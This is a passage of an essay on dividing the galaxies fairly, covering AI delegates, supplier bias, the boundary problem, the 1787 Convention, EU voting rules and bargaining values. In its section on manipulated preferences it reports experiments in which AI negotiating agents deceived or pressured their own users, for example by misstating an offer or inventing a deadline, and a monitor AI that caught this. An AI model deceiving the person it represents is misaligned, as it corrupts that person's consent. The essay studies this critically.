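The surest way to make delegates equal is to give everyone the same one, but its supplier would then have enormous influence. In the model by Chen and colleagues, the company that trains the AI controls the default assumption μ. Suppose the delegates are deciding how many galaxies to leave wild, and each gives the default 40 per cent weight. A company that supplied all the delegates could move the average by 4 percentage points, or 800 million galaxies, by moving the default 10 points. A company with a quarter of the market could move it by 200 million galaxies without having a seat of its own.

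Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring themselves from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a marketplace's owner lends to visitors and may design to favour the owner's interests. An agent that people choose for themselves should be more loyal to them, but a company still has to build it. Training the underlying models is so expensive that there may be few suppliers.

Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal agents if customers can easily switch. But the employees in Anthropic's market couldn't tell which model had served them better, and people have little reason to leave an agent they believe served them well. Customers also learn from repeated purchases, which may not be possible here because the future may be divided only once.

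Independent testing would be a better safeguard. Inspectors could give each company's delegate the same fictional people to represent, with known preferences, and measure how far its positions strayed from those preferences. People could also have another company's delegate check their own delegate's work. But having several suppliers may not restore variety. On HABERMOLT, agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions as similar to one another as the site's own agents did.

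### Manipulated preferences

A delegate can also mislead the person it serves. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, agents acting for a user misled or pressured that user in 14.3 per cent of games. One told its user that the other side had offered $52 when the offer was $48. Another said it would close the deal unless the user objected within two minutes, although the game had no time limit. This behaviour was unrelated to how much the agents earned, so checking the results wouldn't have exposed it. A person's consent to a deal means little if their delegate has misdescribed its terms.

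The researchers caught the agents by having another AI system compare what the agents told their users with the record of the negotiation. A real scheme could guard against this particular problem by running the same check before asking for anyone's consent. It could also record people's preferences before the talks began, so that a delegate couldn't talk its principal into wanting whatever was easiest to get.

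Slower influence would be harder to detect. If someone has taken advice from one company's AI for twenty years, the company may have shaped some of the preferences they state in an honest interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that delegates might eventually vote as people would if they had much more time and knowledge. This could correct for some manipulation, but it would also let a supplier pass off its own opinions as what the person would have concluded. People should at least be able to see how their delegate would vote under their stated preferences and under its prediction of their conclusions, and choose between the two. Newspapers, churches and politicians also shape what people want, so a delegate could be an improvement without being free of influence. But an AI could talk privately with each person every day, which few of them have done.

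### A voice without force

An AI delegate can refuse a deal on a person's behalf, but it can't make others respect the refusal. Even a very persuasive delegate doesn't improve what that person would get if negotiations failed. If eight billion delegates agreed to an equal division, a state that could get more by force might ignore them.

Krier accepts that delegates need a state to enforce their contracts. He also accepts the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that those who hold political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later. But he replies that public records of every deal and automated audits would make cheating riskier for a government. These measures could restrain a government that fears its voters or its courts, but would do little otherwise.

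Delegates might also help people gain power by organising them. In another of Krier's examples, a factory wants to pollute more, and the delegates of 10,000 residents instantly form a coalition and name a single price for accepting it. The residents can charge that price because the factory needs their permission. People without such a legal right would need something else to withhold, such as their work. Delegates could make a general strike almost effortless to organise, but if machines did all the work, a strike would not hurt the owners.

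## Mixed schemes and who chooses the parties

People who can't force their way into a negotiation need a fair procedure for choosing the parties, but somebody has to choose who takes part in that procedure. If governments voted on whether states, companies, persons or value communities should divide the future, they would probably pick states, whereas a vote of all adults might well favor persons. Setting up a separate body to choose the participants doesn't help, because somebody has to choose its members too.

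### The boundary problem

Political theorists call the question of who should take part in a democratic decision the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan argued in 1983 that democratic theory can't solve it, because a vote on who may vote would need an earlier vote, and so on without end. Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, replies that nobody has to vote on it. He starts from the all-affected principle, which holds that people should have influence over decisions that affect their interests. Whom a decision affects depends on its consequences and on people's interests, and we can investigate both.

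Arrhenius imagines Americans holding a referendum on where to test a nuclear weapon. They choose a site near the border, where the wind will carry all the fallout into Mexico. Under the all-affected principle, the vote is flawed because Mexicans had no say, although it would be flawless if only Americans counted.

A correct answer to the boundary problem may therefore exist, but rivals who disagree about it still have to settle on a set of parties. Two governments could each sincerely believe that the other was wrong about who had an interest in the galaxies, and no neutral judge would have authority over both.

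In 2007 Robert Goodin argued that the all-affected principle includes nearly everyone. Lagerspetz (2015) explains the reasoning in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*. Who is affected by a decision often depends on what is decided. Suppose American and Chinese negotiators are considering whether to give Nigerians a share of the galaxies. If they decide against it, nothing changes for Nigerians, so a principle that counted only actual changes would give them no say in their own exclusion. Goodin concludes that everyone who could be affected by any available option should take part. Since money or time spent on one thing could always go to another, he would in principle give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

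Goodin admits this is impractical and suggests looking for the closest workable arrangement. Lagerspetz objects that people wanted the principle in order to draw boundaries, and that Goodin's version doesn't help once practical reasons make boundaries necessary. If all humanity can't decide something together, it doesn't follow that the next largest group should, because the same practical reasons may rule out that group too.

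Lagerspetz also worries about including too many people. If a decision affects a thousand people and a million others may vote on it, the thousand lose control of their own lives. Goodin expects the million to vote more or less at random, so that their votes cancel out, but Lagerspetz points out that real voters have prejudices and opinions about how their neighbours should live.

These objections are strong against letting the whole world vote on a town's parking rules, but much weaker here, because almost anyone alive could gain or lose a galaxy. But Goodin's argument supports giving everyone a vote, which protects them less than a veto or an equal share would, since a majority of eight billion voters could still award themselves everything.

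Including everybody would end Whelan's regress, as Arrhenius notes, but only if people agree on who "everybody" is. Lagerspetz thinks people who don't exist yet can't take part, because they can't authorise a representative. Digital minds could take part, so someone would have to decide before the first vote whether they count.

Another question is whether people with more at stake should have more votes. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), Goodin warns that people would exaggerate their stakes. He prefers giving each person one vote in a body that handles many different matters, because a person with little at stake in one decision has more in another. A body that only divided galaxies would lack this balance, because someone who wanted as much happiness in the universe as possible would always have more at stake than someone content with a house by the sea.

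### Insiders at Philadelphia

People who already have a vote tend to oppose giving it to others, since each new voter dilutes their influence. Goodin's example is Britain's Reform Act of 1832. Before it passed, a radical newspaper trusted that middle-class reformers would then help the poor win the vote. Many of those reformers wanted to keep things as they were once they had the vote.

The same motive affected the choice of parties at the United States Constitutional Convention of 1787. Twelve of the thirteen states sent delegates to Philadelphia to repair a weak union in which each state had one vote. Large states favoured the Virginia Plan, which proposed two chambers with seats in both based on state population. Small states answered with the New Jersey Plan, which kept a single chamber and one vote per state.

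The delegates first had to agree on how they would vote. James Madison of Virginia recorded in *Madison's Notes* (1911) that several Pennsylvanians wanted the large states to refuse the small ones an equal vote in the convention. The Virginians feared this would cause a fatal quarrel and thought it would be easier to talk the small states out of equality later, so they stopped the plan. Each state therefore had one vote when the convention decided whether the states should vote equally under the new constitution.

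On 30 June a New Jersey delegate, David Brearley, proposed sending for New Hampshire's delegates, who had not yet arrived. Madison commented, in the Quill Project's *Records of the Federal Convention*, that everyone understood the motion was meant to add another small state to the opponents of proportional representation. Only New York and New Jersey voted for it. The same day, Gunning Bedford of Delaware told the delegates that their votes had followed their states' interests. He said that even Georgia sided with the large states because it expected to become one.

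Both sides also had principled arguments. James Wilson of Pennsylvania asked whether the delegates were forming a government for men or for "the imaginary beings called States". By his figures, seven small states with 24 of every 90 Americans could overrule six states with the other 66. Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut answered that to survive, the few needed a check on the many, as the House of Lords had in Britain.

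Benjamin Franklin suggested that each state have an equal vote on matters affecting its sovereignty, and that votes on spending be proportional to what each state paid into the treasury. He said that the owners of a ship decided on its voyages in this way. The delegates did not adopt his idea. On 16 July, according to the U.S. Senate's *A Great Compromise*, they agreed by a one-vote margin to create two chambers, a House of Representatives with seats by population and a Senate in which all states were equal.

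Five states voted for the compromise, four voted against it, and Massachusetts was divided. The four opposed had more people in the 1790 census than the five in favor. If the convention had voted by population, as the Pennsylvanians may have hoped, the small states would probably have lost. The Virginians may therefore have decided the outcome before the first session, when they conceded an equal vote to each state.

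Madison thought the delegates were protecting the wrong groups. He saw the serious conflict of interest as one between northern and southern states, chiefly because of slavery, and thought size had little to do with it. He considered a scheme in which one chamber would count only free inhabitants and the other would count slaves in full, so that each region had the advantage in one chamber. He held back from proposing it, partly because he didn't want to encourage the division. The two regions fought the Civil War 74 years later. A treaty that balanced large states against small ones might likewise do nothing about a deeper conflict, such as one between people who want to fill the galaxies with minds and people who want to leave them wild.

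### Weight without representation

Allocating House seats by population required a rule for counting slaves. *The Impact of the Three-fifths Clause on Representation* (2021), from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution, explains that southern delegates wanted to count all of them and northern delegates wanted to count none. They agreed to add three-fifths of a state's slaves to its free population when apportioning both seats and direct taxes.

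Virginia had about 455,000 free people and 293,000 slaves in 1790. At one seat for every 33,000 people, counting only free people would have given it 13 seats, and counting slaves in full would have given it 22. The three-fifths clause gave it 19. Because each state's votes for president depended on its seats in Congress, the clause also strengthened the South in presidential elections. According to a passage quoted in the John Marshall Center's *Pop Civ 3*, the slave states as a whole had about a third more House seats than their free population warranted.

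Commonplace's *Not Three-Fifths of a Person* stresses that the clause gave more power to the states that held slaves, though people often describe it as treating a slave as three-fifths of a person. Slaves couldn't vote, and the extra representatives their states gained by counting them defended slavery. The slaves would have been better off not being counted at all, as the northern delegates wanted.

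Any scheme that weights parties by headcount can have a similar effect. Under a population formula, a dictator's share would grow with the number of people he ruled, even if he passed none of it on to them. A company could increase its share by building digital minds and counting them as members. A sensible precaution would be to let a party count only people who can choose or remove its representative, or who hold the resulting share in their own name. Children would need an exception, with the same trustee safeguards that apply to any child's claim.

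### Double majorities

The European Union counts both states and persons in a single vote. On most matters, a proposal passes the Council, where a minister represents each government, if at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of 27) support it and those states contain at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. Blocking a proposal on population grounds takes at least four states, so Germany, France and Italy can't block one by themselves, although nearly half of the EU's people live there.

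States A, B and C have 60, 30 and 10 people, and a decision needs the support of at least 55 per cent of the states and 65 per cent of the people. Any two states meet the first threshold. A and B together have 90 per cent of the people and A and C have 70, but B and C have only 40. So nothing passes without A, and A needs only one partner, which can be either B or C. B therefore has no more voting power than C, despite having three times as many people.

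A and C could also vote to split the whole resource between themselves and leave B with nothing. B is then not a party in the strict sense, because the agreement doesn't need its consent. Governments can accept this risk in the EU because they vote on hundreds of proposals, and a government that loses one vote may win the next. They would have less reason to accept it for a single, permanent division, unless everyone had agreed beforehand on a minimum share that no majority could take away.

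### The square-root rule

In 1946, the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed a rule meant to give citizens of large and small countries equal influence. *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) sets out the reasoning. Penrose measured a person's voting power as the chance that their vote changes the result when everyone else votes at random.

In a country with N voters, a single vote matters only if the others are almost exactly tied. The chance of that is about

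√(2 / πN)

Each citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote is about one in 1,250 with a million voters and about one in 2,500 with four million. Quadrupling the population only halves the chance because close results become rarer more slowly than the population grows.

A citizen's influence on the Council is their chance of deciding the vote at home, multiplied by their country's chance of deciding the vote in the Council. The first chance shrinks with the square root of the country's population, so the second must grow with it to give every citizen equal influence. A country with four times as many people as another should therefore have twice as much voting power.

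Even if countries get votes in proportion to the square roots of their populations, their voting power also depends on how many votes a proposal needs to pass. The Jagiellonian Compromise, proposed by the Polish scientists Słomczyński and Życzkowski in 2004, sets that threshold so that power closely matches the weights. *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π* (2011) puts the best threshold at 62 per cent of the votes for a union of 25 states and 61.5 per cent for one of 27. It also reports that the plan would give the largest states less power than the Lisbon Treaty, which introduced the double majority, but more than the earlier Treaty of Nice. In *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008), Kirsch and Langner found that both treaties stay far from Penrose's ideal even with the best possible thresholds. Poland, which stood to lose power under the Lisbon rules, campaigned for the plan in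 2007 with the slogan "square root or death", but the governments kept the double majority.

With square-root weights, states A, B and C would have about 47, 33 and 19 per cent of the votes. If a simple majority is enough, any two of them can win, so all three have the same voting power. Three states can form too few different majorities for any threshold to make their power match their shares of the vote, so the rule needs a body with many members.

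Penrose's reasoning doesn't justify dividing the resource 47, 33 and 19 per cent, though these shares fall somewhere between equal states and equal persons. Each citizen of A would get 0.79 per cent, each citizen of B 1.11 and each citizen of C 1.93. Close votes are more common in small countries, which is a reason to give large countries fewer votes per person, but not to give a citizen of C more than twice as many galaxies as a citizen of A. On a world scale, square-root shares would give someone in Tuvalu about 370 times as much as someone in India.

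Even for voting, the rule depends on people deciding independently. If Indians tend to agree because they read the same newspapers, close results in India are much rarer than Penrose's formula implies, so weights closer to population would make people's influence more equal.

### Groups first, members second

Another way to combine units is to have groups bargain with one another first and then divide their shares among their members. The best-known method is the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977. It builds on the Shapley value, which divides what a group can achieve together. If participants join one at a time, each adds some amount to the total, and a participant's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all possible joining orders.

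*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the Owen value in two steps. First, each group plays as a single participant and receives its Shapley value. Each group then uses the Shapley value again to divide that amount among its members, taking into account what they could have obtained by dealing with the other groups on their own. This gives the same result as averaging each member's contribution over only those orders in which the members of each group arrive together.

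Suppose state A has the only launch sites, and B and C can each build probes. A can carry out a project worth 12 with either B or C, and including both adds no value. No party can produce any value alone, and neither can B and C together.

| Groups | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| B and C together | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| A and B together | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Without groups, A adds 12 in the four of six orders where it doesn't arrive first, so it gets 8. If B and C form a bloc, A can no longer choose between them. The project needs both A and the bloc, so each side gets 6. If A and B form a bloc instead, they don't need C, so C gets nothing. A then gets 9 of the 12 because it could have joined with C, while B had no alternative to A.

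B would gain equally from joining A or C, but C's payoff depends entirely on whether B joins it or A. All these mergers help their members because one builder can replace the other. If the project needed all three states, two of them would reduce their combined share from 8 to 6 by merging, as in the joint-bargaining paradox.

The Owen value treats groups in equal positions equally, whatever their size. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) mentions a variant by Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga that weights groups by their number of members. Under this variant, if B and C formed a bloc, the bloc would get 8 and A would get 4, so each of the three would end up with 4.

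Nested bargaining has a less obvious drawback. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) points out that Owen's model leaves out alliances between part of one group and part of another. If states bargain first, environmentalists in the United States and China can't bargain together and each have to persuade their own government. If value communities bargained first and divided their shares by country afterwards, two Americans with different values would find it just as hard to act together as Americans. So people would fight over which level came first. In the earlier example of a hundred people, a member of Z who lives in C would get 3.3 per cent of the resource if the three states split it equally and then divided their shares equally among residents, but 2.1 per cent if the three value communities did so among members.

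### States as enforcers, persons as owners

Franklin would have used different voting rules for different questions. A division of the future could go further and give states and persons different jobs. States would agree to keep the peace and protect everybody's property, and persons would hold the claims. The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 comes close to this design.

Only the states would be parties, and whether they would consent depends on whom their governments serve. In the earlier example, A could seize 40 per cent of the resource, B and C could seize 10 per cent each, and conflict would destroy the rest. If every person had an equal claim, A's citizens would get 60 per cent in total, B's 30 and C's 10. A and B would get much more than by fighting, and C would get the same. Governments that cared only about their citizens' total could accept this, though C might want a little extra.

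A ruling family in A would see it differently, because it could control 40 per cent of everything by fighting, whereas the treaty would leave each member with 1 per cent. It might insist that governments keep the 60 per cent of the resource they could have seized, and that persons share only the remaining 40. The design therefore leaves the most to existing rulers in the countries where they are least accountable.

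Governments would also keep their weapons. A government that protects a claim can tax it, restrict its use or stop protecting it, and a citizen with 2.5 galaxies could do little about it. If people may sell their claims, the rich would keep a good deal of power too. A commenter on *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* argues that great wealth also tends to grow by legal means, because the rich can pay to get favourable laws passed. A ban on sales would stop the rich from buying galaxies, but they could still lobby the governments that protect the claims.

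### Persons who pool their claims

In a second design, persons hold the claims and pool them with others who want the same things. Members would gain nothing by splitting a pool in two, as with value communities weighted by headcount. AI delegates could find like-minded people anywhere in the world and manage the trades between pools.

A pool's leaders would have less power than the leaders of a value community that was itself a party. Catholics who disagreed with the pope, for example, could leave and take their galaxies with them. But if members can leave whenever they like, a pool can't make credible long-term promises, and people may rely on others to support its shared causes. Fixed terms of membership would be a reasonable compromise. They could last perhaps a few decades at first, while people learned how well their pool kept its promises.

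The main weakness of this design is that it formally leaves governments with very little. A pool has no army, so if China's government forbade its citizens to pool their claims with a religious movement abroad, the movement could only protest. In the hundred-person example, a ban by state B would remove five of Z's sixteen members and cut its pool from 16 per cent of the resource to 11. The treaty between states would have to include a right to pool across borders, and rulers who feared organised opposition would want something in return. Organised groups would also start with an advantage, as they would if value communities were the parties, and a billionaire could pay people to join a pool that served his own aims.

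The two designs fit together if states agree to protect pools as well as individual owners. The states could eventually hand this protection over to Forethought's AI guards, which could also enforce contracts between pools in different star systems. Each settlement would govern itself, apart from a short list of universal rules.

Somebody would still have to be able to change the universal rules. Forethought suggests that the guards might accept a new prohibition if everyone votes for it. This raises the boundary problem again on a far larger scale, because someone would have to decide whether "everyone" includes copies, newly created minds and settlers who won't hear about the vote for two million years. If the rules are too easy to change, whoever can create the most voters controls the guards, but if they are too hard to change, the governments and companies that wrote the first version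 keep their influence long after they have lost their armies and markets.

Forethought also suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once the reachable star systems are all settled and the expansion of space has carried the galaxies out of contact. The boundary problem would then be easier, since nothing people decided in one galaxy could affect anyone in another.
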